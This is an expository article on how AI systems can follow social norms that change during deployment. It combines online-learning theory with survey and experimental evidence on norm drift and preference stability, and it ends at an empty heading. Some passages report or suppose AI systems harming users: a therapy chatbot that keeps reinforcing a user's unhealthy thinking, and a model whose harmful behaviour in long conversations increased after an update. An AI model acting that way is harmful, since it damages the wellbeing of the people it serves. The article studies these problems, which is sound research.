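# Following Human Norms That Change While an AI System Is Deployed

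## Human norms as limits that move while a system runs

A social norm is a shared rule about what behaviour is acceptable, such as how bluntly one may criticise a colleague's work or which facts about a neighbour one may pass on. People who use an artificial intelligence (AI) system expect it to follow such rules, but the rules change while the system is in use. What counted as rude or private ten years ago may not today, and sometimes a norm changes within weeks. Such change, in a norm or in a person's preference, is called drift.

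An AI system that follows a changing norm acts, learns afterwards whether people found the action acceptable, and acts again under a norm that may have changed in the meantime. Research on this problem comes from AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, and from online learning, the branch of mathematics that studies repeated decisions when feedback arrives only after each one.

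### A snapshot of human judgement

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to continue text. Their developers then fit them to human judgements. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. The developers use many such pairs to train a reward model, a second network that scores answers, and then adjust the language model until its answers score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the language model on the pairs themselves. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, point out that in both methods the training signal stops changing when data collection ends, and nothing updates it automatically during deployment.

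Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this in symbols. Let $\theta_t$ stand for a person's state of mind at time $t$, and $R_{\theta_t}$ for the scores that person would then give. On one reading of reward modelling, the developer learns $R_{\theta_0}$ at the start and trains the system to maximise

$$\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

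where $s_t$ is the situation and $a_t$ the action. Every later action earns the score that the earlier person would have given it. Their example is a therapy chatbot for a user named Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy habits of thought when the developer learns his preferences. The chatbot goes on encouraging those habits even if Charlie would have come to question them.

Retraining the model is possible but clumsy. According to *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of how language models can keep learning, the traditional procedure must be re-run in full to take in a later change, which is impractical when a new regulation or cultural norm calls for one targeted correction. Another problem would exist even if norms stayed the same. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) observes that RLHF relies on judgements people can give on the spot. If someone likes a piece of advice at first but regrets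 it days later, RLHF uses only the first judgement.

The snapshot is less rigid than this may suggest, because a language model also responds to instructions it receives while running. A company can update those instructions when expectations change. Tomašev and colleagues add that a model trained to use judgement should, in principle, cope better with changed circumstances than one trained on rigid rules. But someone still has to notice that the norm has changed and update the instructions.

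### Norms, preferences and written rules

A norm belongs to a group, and it can exist without anyone having enacted it. Many people, for example, think it fine to say that you love a gift you dislike. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in which the company Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave, mentions this norm but departs from it by requiring that Claude not tell even white lies. A developer can thus hold a system to a stricter standard than people apply to each other.

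A preference belongs to one person, so it can change without any change in a shared standard. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who for health reasons asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Some time later, she asks it to forget that and help her order fast food. The assistant doesn't have to detect the change, because Alice announces it, but whether it should obey her earlier request or her later one remains an open question.

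Written rules have an author, often the operator, which is the company that builds a product on someone else's model. Askell and colleagues imagine an airline whose customer-service assistant carries the instruction "Do not discuss current weather conditions even if asked to." No social norm forbids talking about the weather, but the airline presumably wants to avoid seeming to give authoritative advice on delays. When the airline edits the instruction, the limit changes at a known moment, and the assistant can read the new text.

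These limits affect one another. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, contains hard rules that no developer or user can override and defaults that they can. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a roast. The request generally takes priority over the default policy against abuse, so one person's preference changes the limit for one conversation. Public norms change the Spec itself more slowly. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide, found that they largely agreed with the Spec, and made some changes where respondents disagreed. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) argues that keeping systems aligned may require such consultations at regular intervals, through voting or other means. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour zero to three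 months ahead, and acknowledges that training can lag behind updates to it.

The same mathematics can describe a norm, a preference and a written rule, since each sets a limit on what the system may do. Norms are the hardest to follow, because nobody announces when they change and the system has to infer the change from how people react.

### Drift in people and change in the model

People's reactions can also change because the system did. A provider may retrain a model, compress it to save money or alter its standing instructions, often under the same product name. This is model change, and it calls for a different remedy from drift. Kaplan (2026) reviews several cases in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. In one, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to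 helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. An operator who counted complaints over those two months might have concluded that public standards had changed.

Models change often enough to matter. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the access points through which programs query a model, every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Their method sends a prompt as short as the letter "x" and checks whether the probabilities that the model assigns to the first piece of its answer have changed. The method cannot tell a retrained model from new hardware or software, but it involves no human judgement, so changes in people's judgement cannot explain the result. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that the model users receive may also differ from the one described in the compliance documents.

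A model's behaviour can change even when its parameters don't. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, making a growing share of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share passed three quarters. Without that reasoning, the same model's answers worsened steadily as the share grew. An operator who turns reasoning off to save time could therefore change the system's behaviour abruptly, even if neither the model nor the public has changed.

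### The decision problem, round by round

Online learning describes the task as a sequence of rounds, where a round is one decision by the system followed by whatever feedback it gets. In the version that Sarkar and Sinha (2025), in *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, analyse, round $t$ runs as follows:

1. The system chooses an action $x_t$ from a fixed set $\mathcal{X}$ of possible actions.
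2. It then learns two functions. The loss $f_t$ gives a number for how unhelpful each action was in that round, and lower is better. The constraint function $g_t$ is positive for actions that break the norm of that round and zero or negative for the rest.
3. The system incurs the loss $f_t(x_t)$. If $g_t(x_t)$ is above zero, it has also broken the norm by that amount.

The order of these steps makes the problem hard. The set $\mathcal{X}$ of possible actions stays the same, but the subset that people accept, $\{x \in \mathcal{X} : g_t(x) \le 0\}$, shifts between rounds, and the system learns what that subset was only after acting. Sarkar and Sinha let an opponent see $x_t$ before choosing the functions. A guarantee that holds under this assumption does not depend on norms changing in any regular way, so it can be used without assuming that the public behaves like this opponent.

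The theory does ask for regularity within each round. Both functions must be convex, which means that a straight line between two points on the graph never dips below the graph:

$$f_t(\lambda x + (1-\lambda) y) \le \lambda f_t(x) + (1-\lambda) f_t(y) \quad \text{for } 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

Convexity of the constraint means that if people accept two actions, they also accept every blend of the two. Convexity also makes local information useful, because the slope at the chosen action shows which direction leads to improvement.

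Moving the action from $x$ to $y$ changes the loss or the constraint by at most $G\|x-y\|$, where the constant $G$ bounds their slopes. The diameter $D$ is the largest distance between any two actions in $\mathcal{X}$. If some action $u$ was acceptable in round $t$, the constraint violation in that round is at most $GD$, because $g_t(x_t) \le g_t(u) + G\|x_t - u\| \le GD$.

### An assistant that chooses how frank to be

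Suppose an assistant comments on people's work and chooses only how frank to be, a level $x$ between 0 (says nothing critical) and 1 (holds nothing back). Franker comments are more useful, so the loss is $f_t(x) = -x$. In round $t$ the audience tolerates frankness up to $c_t$, which gives the constraint $g_t(x) = x - c_t$. Both functions are straight lines and therefore convex, and $G = D = 1$. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (Aggarwal, 2026) uses the same actions and loss, with a limit of one half, in its proofs of what no algorithm can achieve.

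Penalizing the assistant for holding back matches developers' own view. Askell and colleagues insist that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe.

Suppose the developers survey the audience before release and find a limit of 0.6. A "snapshot" assistant always stays at 0.6. A "follower" starts at 0.6, then in each later round uses the limit it learned in the previous one.

| Round | Limit $c_t$ | Follower plays | Follower's $g_t$ | Snapshot plays | Snapshot's $g_t$ |
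|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | +0.3 | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.6 | +0.1 |

In round 2 the audience accepts more frankness than before, and both assistants hold back more than they need to. The follower adjusts to the higher limit in round 3. The limit then drops to 0.4, perhaps after a news story about a cruel chatbot, and the follower oversteps it by more than the snapshot does because it had become franker. In round 5 the follower has come down to 0.4, while the snapshot is still too frank.

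Both assistants end with a total usefulness of 3.0 and a total excess of 0.3. An assistant that knew every limit in advance would have played $c_t$ each time, for a total usefulness of 2.9 and no excess. The two real assistants were more useful, but only by exceeding limits and offending people. Total loss therefore doesn't show whether an assistant stayed within the limits, so the theory tracks violations separately.

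Whether the follower does better than the snapshot depends on how the limit moves. If the limit now stays at 0.5 for a hundred rounds, the snapshot adds 0.1 of excess in each round, 10 in total, and the follower adds none. If the limit instead flips between 0.7 and 0.4 every round, the follower is always one step behind. It averages 0.55 in usefulness and oversteps by 0.3 every second round, whereas the snapshot gets 0.6 and oversteps by 0.2. From round 2 on, the follower's $g_t$ equals $c_{t-1} - c_t$, the latest fall in the limit. Tomašev and colleagues simulate both a random walk in small steps and rare shocks many times larger. In the random walk, the follower oversteps slightly in each round where the limit falls, while a shock that lowers the limit makes it overstep by a large amount in one round.

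The follower could not have predicted the drop in round 4 from the earlier rounds. If the limit can fall anywhere at any time, only $x = 0$ is safe, and an assistant that always chooses $x = 0$ is useless. Sarkar and Sinha therefore aim to keep the total violation small, rather than expecting the system to satisfy the constraint in every round.

The example also shows why a change in the model is easy to mistake for drift in the norm. Suppose an assistant is at 0.6 and the limit is 0.7. If the audience becomes stricter and the limit falls to 0.5, the assistant exceeds it by 0.1. If an update instead moves the assistant to 0.8 while the limit stays at 0.7, the excess is also 0.1, and the complaints may look the same.

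### What a single number leaves out

The model's most obvious omission is context. Askell and colleagues discuss a user who claims to be a nurse and asks about medication overdoses. Claude should be more willing to answer if the operator says it works with intensive-care teams, and should probably decline if the operator warns that users may be emotionally vulnerable. In the frankness example, a limit of 0.7 followed by one of 0.4 might mean that the norm changed, or only that the second conversation took place after a funeral. A better model would let the limit depend on circumstances the system can observe before it acts, so that a change in circumstances isn't mistaken for a change in the norm.

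Groups also disagree. If half the audience tolerates frankness up to 0.8 and half only up to 0.3, an assistant that uses the average of 0.55 offends half the people it talks to. Requiring everyone's acceptance keeps the problem convex but lets the strictest group set the limit at 0.3 for all. Both choices work mathematically, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer one. Current training tends to make the choice implicitly. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) notes that alignment methods often pool differing preferences into a single signal. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats diversity of preferences, conflicts of priority (between a user's wishes and the law, say) and change over time as separate challenges, and the frankness example includes only the last.

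Rules with exceptions can break convexity. *Claude's Constitution* allows Claude to decline to share information or to share it fully, but not to create a false impression by selective emphasis. Disclosing nothing and disclosing everything can therefore both be acceptable while disclosing some part is not. The bound $G$ can also fail, because adding one slur makes a tolerable sentence intolerable with no gradual change in between.

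Finally, the model assumes the current limit is the right one. Tomašev and colleagues concede the same problem in their simulations, which do not distinguish adaptive drift from harmful drift. If a society's norms were shifting in ways that eroded human rights, a system that followed them faithfully would score perfectly, even though one that kept following the old norms might do less harm.

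## How social norms have changed, in surveys and experiments

In the frankness example, following the latest limit worked well when the limit moved once and stayed there, while keeping to the original limit worked well when it flipped back and forth. Social scientists have studied how real norms change by asking people the same questions years apart, and by setting up small groups and watching a convention change within them.

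### Everyday manners over twenty years

*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies. The survey covered 15 ordinary behaviours, such as arguing, crying and eating, each in ten situations, such as a funeral or a public park. Participants rated a random selection of the 150 combinations on a six-point scale from "extremely inappropriate" to "extremely appropriate", and a society's average rating served as its norm. Some participants also judged what a person who disapproved would object to, for instance that the behaviour was vulgar, was inconsiderate or made no sense.

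People in different societies largely disapprove of the same things, and norms vary far more between situations than between societies. Societies that put care, fairness and liberty ahead of loyalty, authority and purity are more permissive overall, especially about vulgarity, but stricter about behaviour that bothers others. These priorities account for 57% of the variation in overall permissiveness between societies.

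Eriksson and colleagues measured change by comparing their ratings with those another team had collected between 2000 and 2003. The older survey included 12 of the behaviours, so the comparison covers 120 combinations and, in the main analysis, 22 societies. Overall, norms barely changed, becoming more permissive by 0.03 points on the six-point scale, though individual behaviours changed more.

| Behaviour | Average change in rating | Societies where the rating rose |
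|---|---|---|
| Crying | +0.56 | 100% |
| Listening to headphones | +0.48 | 95% |
| Eating | +0.28 | 86% |
| Cursing | +0.09 | 59% |
| Bargaining | 0.00 | 41% |
| Laughing out loud | −0.19 | 41% |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 14% |
| Flirting | −0.34 | 18% |

The 12 changes average a rise of about 0.06, but their average size, ignoring direction, is 0.21. A developer who tracked a single score for how permissive the public is would miss most of the change.

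Eriksson and colleagues explain why norms moved in opposite directions with the theory that economic development makes people place more value on liberty and care, and less on tradition and purity. People who value liberty more should tolerate more behaviour in general. If they also care more about each other, they should tolerate less of whatever burdens others, and arguing burdens others more than wearing headphones does. Before collecting their data, the researchers used the same theory to predict that vulgar behaviour would have become more acceptable, but it had become less acceptable. They suggest that people now see vulgarity as a kind of harm because it offends others. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and it fits flirting, which became less acceptable, better than their other example, cursing, which became slightly more acceptable.

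The researchers controlled for age and gender, but they used convenience samples, often of students, so other differences between the old and new samples could account for some of these small changes.

### Why manners drift

US ratings go back to 1974, when two psychologists had college students rate everyday behaviours on a scale from 0 to 9. In *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States now and 50 years ago*, Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova (2023) put similar questions to 555 Americans and also asked how loud, aggressive, space-consuming and pleasurable each behaviour was. Most of the 14 behaviours in both studies had become less acceptable, and the ratings for fighting and arguing fell furthest. The more a behaviour imposed on bystanders, the more its rating fell. How pleasant it was for the person doing it did not affect the change, although it does help explain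 which behaviours people accept today.

The explanation is called moral argument theory. Suppose one bus passenger thinks shouting is fine and another disagrees. The objector can say that shouting disturbs everyone else, and arguments about harm or unfairness tend to persuade people. The shouter may enjoy shouting, but people seldom offer that as an argument. Over many such conversations, more people start disapproving than stop, so the norm changes gradually without a triggering event. Eriksson, Strimling and Vartanova expect this change to continue.

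This study found that American manners became stricter overall, whereas the global study found a slight loosening. The overall direction depends on which behaviours a study lists, and this probably explains much of the difference, since the 1974 list included fighting, shouting and belching.

The evidence is thin because it covers only 14 behaviours. The new participants were also more varied than the students of 1974. The researchers reply that participants order the behaviours almost identically whether they are young or old, liberal or conservative. But two groups can agree on the order and still differ in how strict they are, so the general fall since 1974 is less certain than the finding that behaviours which impose on others fell furthest.

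### What a pandemic changed

A shock might change norms faster than argument does. Researchers surveyed people about norms in 43 countries between April and December 2019, then repeated the survey between March and July 2020, in the first months of COVID-19. The two surveys had 30,431 respondents in total. The researchers expected norms to tighten across the board, because societies with a history of disease and war tend to have stricter norms.

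Only handwashing, the norm most closely related to the threat, changed. Respondents chose which of six occasions called for washing one's hands, and the average number chosen rose from 4.07 to 4.50. It rose in 41 of the 42 countries with usable answers, and more where people feared the virus more. The strictness of a government's measures made no measurable difference. Norms about other conduct, such as listening to headphones at a funeral, shifted by 0.03 on a six-point scale, and that shift disappeared once the analysis accounted for differences between countries. People reported punishing rule-breakers slightly less often than before.

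Norms may take longer than a few months to tighten more widely, and no country escaped the pandemic, so there was no comparison group. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that people become stricter about everything after one alarming event.

### A fast change and a partial reversal

Attitudes to same-sex marriage in the United States changed far more than everyday manners did. Gallup (2026) has asked Americans since 1996 whether the law should recognise these marriages. Support rose from 27% that year to 71% in 2022, an average of 1.7 percentage points a year. Between 2009 and 2018 it rose from 40% to 67%, or three points a year. An opinion about the law is not quite a social norm, but the share who called gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable also rose, from 40% in 2001 to 71% in 2022.

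Even the change in public opinion on same-sex marriage was gradual. In June 2015 the Supreme Court required every state to allow these marriages, so the written rule changed in a day. Gallup measured support at 60% that May and 58% in July, a difference well within sampling error. Opinion had been changing for years before the ruling and kept changing afterwards.

Support has since fallen six points nationally, to 65%, but the change differed by party. According to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), support fell from 55% to 37% among Republicans between 2022 and 2026 and stayed at 87% among Democrats.

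Other attitudes may be turning too. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* reports that acceptance of five of 20 behaviours, including gambling and using birth control, fell six to nine points in a single year. Gallup put each question to only about 750 people, so a six-point fall is close to what chance can produce, and only another year's figures can show whether opinion has turned.

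Downey's *Sexual morality* shows that nearly all Americans think it is wrong for a married person to have sex with someone else, and that this share has barely changed in more than 50 years. In the same survey, opposition to same-sex relations fell by almost 50 points over the last 30 of those years. The rate of change measured for one norm is therefore weak evidence of how fast another will change.

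### How a norm moves though no individual changes

Older people die, younger people with different views reach adulthood, and the average view shifts even if everyone keeps the opinion they always had. Sociologists call this cohort replacement, a cohort being all the people born in the same period. Let $w_c(t)$ be the share of adults at time $t$ who belong to cohort $c$, and $a_c(t)$ the share of that cohort who accept some behaviour. Acceptance in the whole population is then

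$$A(t) = \sum_c w_c(t)\, a_c(t).$$

Cohort replacement changes the weights $w_c$. When people change their minds, $a_c$ changes.

The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do* describes a shift in opinion that came almost entirely from younger generations replacing older ones. In 1972, 42% of Americans wanted public libraries to ban communist books, including 55% of those born before 1928, 37% of people aged 27 to 44, and 25% of the youngest adults. By 2019 only a quarter of Americans wanted a ban, although opinion within each of those cohorts had barely changed. Most of the oldest group had died, and people with views like those of the youngest had taken their place.

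For same-sex relations, Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, separated the two processes. They used the answers of 39,772 Americans to the General Social Survey, a long-running national study, and fitted the equation

$$\text{acceptance} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{survey year} + \beta_2 \times \text{birth year}.$$

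Multiplying $\beta_1$ by the length of a period gives the change within cohorts. Multiplying $\beta_2$ by the rise in the average birth year gives the part due to replacement. The share of people who saw nothing wrong in same-sex relations rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018, and the two processes contributed as follows, in percentage points:

| Period | Change within cohorts | Cohort replacement |
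|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 | +8.2 |

Acceptance hardly changed until 1991, because people became less accepting as they aged while more accepting cohorts replaced older ones. After that, both individual change and cohort replacement increased acceptance. The method cannot separate the effect of birth year from that of age, so the estimate of how much each process contributed is approximate.

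Replacement contributed between 0.3 and 0.5 points a year. As Rosenfeld notes in *Moving a Mountain*, it is inherently slow because it depends on older generations dying. Changes within cohorts added 1.3 points a year after 2002. A norm that moves by several points a year is therefore probably moving because people are changing their minds. The recent decline in support for same-sex marriage is an example. Replacement should still be raising support, since 78% of adults under 35 supported same-sex marriage in Gallup's 2026 poll, against 52% of those aged 55 and over. Unless sampling error explains the fall, enough people have turned against same-sex marriage to outweigh the effect of replacement.

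Changes of mind on this scale seem to be unusual. The Economist calls same-sex marriage an exception among political issues, because support rose by about 30 points within each generation after 2004. In *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) tested whether adults keep updating their views as they learn new things, or settle on a view early in life and later give answers that vary around it. The second account fitted somewhat better across 183 questions that the same Americans answered repeatedly. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) objects that such findings come from studies that followed people only briefly. Using six long-running studies, it argues that early influences matter but that adults can still change, for instance after a major life transition.

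If most people keep their views, an assistant could remember one user's preferences for years and usually be right about that user. Its default behaviour towards strangers would still go out of date, because more and more of them would be younger people with different views.

### What repeated surveys leave out

Most of these figures come from repeated cross-sections, surveys that put the same question to a new sample each time. They measure the difference between two dates but not how opinion changed in between. For example, *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations* reports that American opinion became more conservative in the 1980s, was more liberal through much of the 1990s, turned sharply conservative around 2000 and has drifted in a liberal direction since. Two surveys at well-chosen dates would show no change. Eriksson and colleagues have data from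 only two dates, so crying may have become more acceptable steadily over twenty years or all at once in the last three.

When each survey draws a new sample, researchers also cannot tell which people changed their minds. Even within a cohort, the average stays the same if as many people come to accept a behaviour as turn against it. To see such changes, researchers must question the same people again and allow for those who answer inconsistently without having changed their minds.

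The context in which a survey question is asked can affect the results as much as years of change in public opinion. In 2004 Gallup measured support for same-sex marriage at 33% in early March, 42% in May and 32% in July. Only the May poll asked about gay rights and relations before the marriage question. The wording also differed slightly. Americans are unlikely to have changed their minds twice in five months, so the differences in the questions probably caused most of the jump.

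### Tipping points

Surveys a year apart are too infrequent to show a group in the middle of changing its norms. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) created new conventions to study how conventions are overturned. They recruited 194 people and assigned them to ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each encounter, two members saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Each then moved on to a new partner. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then introduced confederates who pushed a different name.

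Whether the new name spread depended on how many confederates a group had. In five groups, confederates made up less than 25% of members, and the old name survived. By the end, only 6% of the other members on average were using the new one. In the other five groups, confederates made up between 25% and 31% of members, and at least 72% of the other members adopted the new name. In one matched pair of groups, the new name spread only in the group with one more confederate.

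Centola and colleagues explain the threshold with a model in which people remember their last dozen or so encounters and choose the name most likely to match their partner's. If 15% of partners use the new name, the chance that it makes up most of someone's last twelve encounters is about 0.07%. If 25% use it, the chance is 1.4%. Each person who switches makes others more likely to switch, because they encounter the new name more often. Below the threshold, people who switch mostly meet the old name and return to it, as they did in the experiment.

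The researchers stress that 25% is not a universal figure, and earlier estimates ranged from 10% to 40%. The experiment's convention, a name for a face, also carried no moral weight, whereas people often hold to real norms out of conviction. In simulations that gave people a bias towards the established convention, a slightly larger minority still overturned it, but no one in the experiment itself had such a conviction. The difficulty of predicting a switch probably does carry over to real norms. A group with 25% dissenters is about to change, but at first it looks much the same as a group with 21%, which is not.

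### From years to conversations

The findings fall into three patterns:

| Pattern | Norm or attitude | Change | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow drift | Arguing, 22 societies | −0.31 on a six-point scale | About 22 years |
| Slow drift, though faster | Support for same-sex marriage, US | +27 points | 9 years |
| Sudden switch | Hand washing, 42 countries | +0.43 of six occasions | About a year or less |
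| Sudden switch | Name for a face, groups with at least 25% confederates | 72–100% of other members switched | One experiment |
| No change | Disapproval of extramarital sex, US | Barely any | Over 50 years |
| No change | Most everyday norms during early COVID-19 | 0.03 on a six-point scale | About a year or less |

An AI system meets a norm one conversation at a time, so the rate that matters to it is change per conversation. Take arguing, the behaviour closest to frank criticism. Its rating fell by 0.31 on a scale that spans five points, from 1 to 6. Suppose that the limit on an assistant's frankness, which runs from 0 to 1, fell in proportion and at a steady pace, and that the assistant holds a million conversations a day. Then the limit falls by

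$$\frac{0.31}{5 \times 22} \approx 0.0028 \text{ per year}, \qquad \frac{0.0028}{365} \approx 0.000008 \text{ per million conversations.}$$

An assistant that has a thousand conversations a day takes 2.7 years to reach a million, and the limit falls by about 0.008 in that time. The norm changes a thousand times more per conversation for this assistant than for one that has a million conversations a day, because it changes at the same speed over time for both.

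The weakest assumption is that people hold an assistant to the standard they apply to each other, since none of these surveys asked what people accept from an AI system. The figure of 0.31 is also a minimum. If the rating rose and fell between the two surveys, it changed by more than 0.31 in total, and the mathematical guarantees depend on that total.

Slow drift of this kind does little harm in any one conversation. If the larger assistant starts exactly at the limit and ignores the drift for a year, it never oversteps by more than 0.0028, and its total excess is about 500,000 over 365 million conversations. If the limit instead drops by 0.3 overnight, as it did in round 4 of the frankness example, and the developers need a week to respond, seven million conversations overstep by 0.3 each. The total excess is then 2.1 million, about four times as much as from a year of drift.

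## Telling a change of mind from an inconsistent answer

A survey of a whole population averages over thousands of people, so one careless answer hardly matters. An assistant that adapts to one user has only that user's reactions to learn from. If the user accepts a blunt comment on Monday and objects to a similar one on Thursday, they may have become less tolerant of bluntness. But they may also react inconsistently to any comment near the limit of what they accept, in which case an assistant that adjusts after each reaction is responding to random variation.

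### The same patients, shown again

To find out how often people contradict themselves, researchers have to ask the same question more than once. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Vijay Keswani and colleagues asked participants the same questions more than once about which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features, including the number of dependent children, the years of life to be gained, past violent crimes and time on the waiting list.

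Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to five sessions, about two days apart. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the patients' positions on the screen so that participants would not recognise these pairs. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks.

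For each repeated pair, Keswani and colleagues calculated

$$\text{response stability} = \frac{\text{times the participant chose their usual patient}}{\text{times the pair appeared}}.$$

Someone who chose patient A nine times and patient B once scores 90%. Depending on the pair, participants departed from their usual choice in 6% to 20% of answers on average. They were most consistent when nearly every feature favoured the same patient, and less consistent when some features favoured one patient and some the other. The score can't fall below 50%, and someone who chose by flipping a coin ten times would average 62%, because ten flips usually produce more of one side than the other.

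People seem to waver when they think both patients have about equal claims. An earlier and smaller study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), analysed answers from 52 people who judged similar pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. At most 1% of answers departed from the participant's usual choice on three pairs where almost everyone agreed, compared with 12% to 14% on three pairs that divided the participants. Accidental choices explain little of this, since participants were asked to confirm each choice and went back less than 2% of the time. Unusual answers also took longer, averaging 13.7 seconds for one pair, against 9.1 seconds for usual answers.

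Answers about close cases reveal the most about where a person draws the line, but they are also the least reliable.

### How often a fixed view contradicts itself

Suppose a person has a fixed view on some question but gives the wrong answer, by their own standards, 10% of the time. If someone asks them twice, their answers conflict when exactly one of the two is wrong. The chance of that is

$$2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18.$$

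So 18% of such pairs of answers conflict even though the person never changed their mind. The same person would score about 90% on response stability, which counts single answers rather than pairs. A researcher who asked twice and treated every conflict as a change of mind would record many changes that never happened.

Asking twice in one session gives an estimate of the noise, because a session lasted about 22 minutes and few people change their moral views that fast. If $e$ is the error rate, two answers from the same session conflict with probability

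$$d_{\text{within}} = 2e(1-e).$$

Now take two answers from different sessions, and let $c$ be the probability that the person's view flipped in between. If it didn't flip, the answers conflict with probability $d_{\text{within}}$, as before. If it did, they conflict when both answers are correct for their time or both are wrong, which has probability $1 - d_{\text{within}}$. Altogether,

$$d_{\text{across}} = (1-c)\,d_{\text{within}} + c\,(1-d_{\text{within}}), \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = \frac{d_{\text{across}} - d_{\text{within}}}{1 - 2d_{\text{within}}}.$$

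With a 10% error rate and a 10% chance of a flip between sessions, answers from different sessions conflict 24.4% of the time, compared with 18% for answers from the same session. The formula then recovers the chance of a flip, $c = 0.064/0.64 = 0.1$. Only about a third of the conflicts between sessions involve a changed view.

The kidney study contains both kinds of repeat, but Keswani and colleagues combine them in one stability score, so their figure of 6% to 20% mixes noise and change in unknown proportions. The two could be separated for the group as a whole, because the 404 participants provide more than 7,000 pairs of answers from the same session, enough to estimate the conflict rate to within about one percentage point. A single participant provides at most 30 such pairs, which gives a standard error of about seven points, more than the difference between 18% and 24.4%. Researchers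 can therefore use data like these to estimate how much people change, but not to identify which participants changed.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. A participant who remembers their first answer and repeats it will seem more consistent within a session than they are, so the formula will count some of their inconsistency between sessions as a change of mind. A bad mood that lasts a whole session has a similar effect, because it shifts both answers the same way and is gone by the next session.

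### Whether people change how they decide

A participant could answer the six repeated pairs steadily and still change how they weigh the features in general. To check, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each participant's 60 choices in each session. They then had two of these models judge the same 10,000 random pairs of patients. If $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pairs on which the models agreed, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ the share on which they would agree by chance, then

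$$\text{model stability} = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}.$$

A value of 1 means that the models always agree, and 0 that they agree no more than chance would produce.

Sixty choices give only a rough estimate of how a person decides, so two session models will disagree somewhat even if the person never changes. To measure how much, Boerstler and colleagues simulated a chooser who applied a fixed list of rules without error, starting with "the patient who has waited longer gets the kidney". Models fitted to different sessions of this chooser agreed on 89% of all possible pairs. For real participants the figure was 80%, so more than half of the disagreement between a person's sessions would have appeared even if the person had been perfectly consistent. Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining nine percentage points as evidence that people change their way of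 deciding. But a person with a fixed approach who sometimes errs would also fall below 89%.

The effect of time is better evidence that people changed their minds. If people only made random errors at a constant rate, their answers in the first session would match those in the fifth about as often as those in the second. Keswani and colleagues found that agreement between sessions fell as the time between them grew. The correlation was weak, at −0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1, and participants who left longer gaps may also have been less careful.

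The researchers then divided participants at the median of each measure, which gave four groups:

| Answers to repeated pairs | Session models | Participants | How their decisions developed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied more and more on the feature they valued most |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Did the same, but began by weighing more features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Weighed many features throughout |
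| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Weighed many features, and changed how much each one counted |

Splitting at the median puts about half the participants on the unstable side no matter how stable people are, so the group sizes do not show how common change is. The evidence of real change in the 153 people who were unstable on both measures is also weaker than it looks. The researchers added up the changes in each person's weights from session to session, and that sum can only grow, even if the weights vary at random around a fixed average. They accept that this group may have answered more randomly. Its members spent less time on each choice than the 55 people whose session models were stable.

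Instability made people harder to predict. When Keswani and colleagues trained a neural network on each participant's own choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. With a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's choices together, the difference was five points, though this model made more errors in every group. Some of the difference is unavoidable, because if a person errs 10% of the time, even a perfect model of their views will mispredict 10% of their answers.

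For the people unstable on both measures, however, networks trained on the choices from session 1, 3 or 4 made more errors the further ahead they had to predict. The trend for session 2 was not quite statistically significant. Constant noise would not make predictions worse over time, so some of these participants probably did change how they decided over about a week, unless they merely grew more erratic.

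### Attitudes that return to where they started

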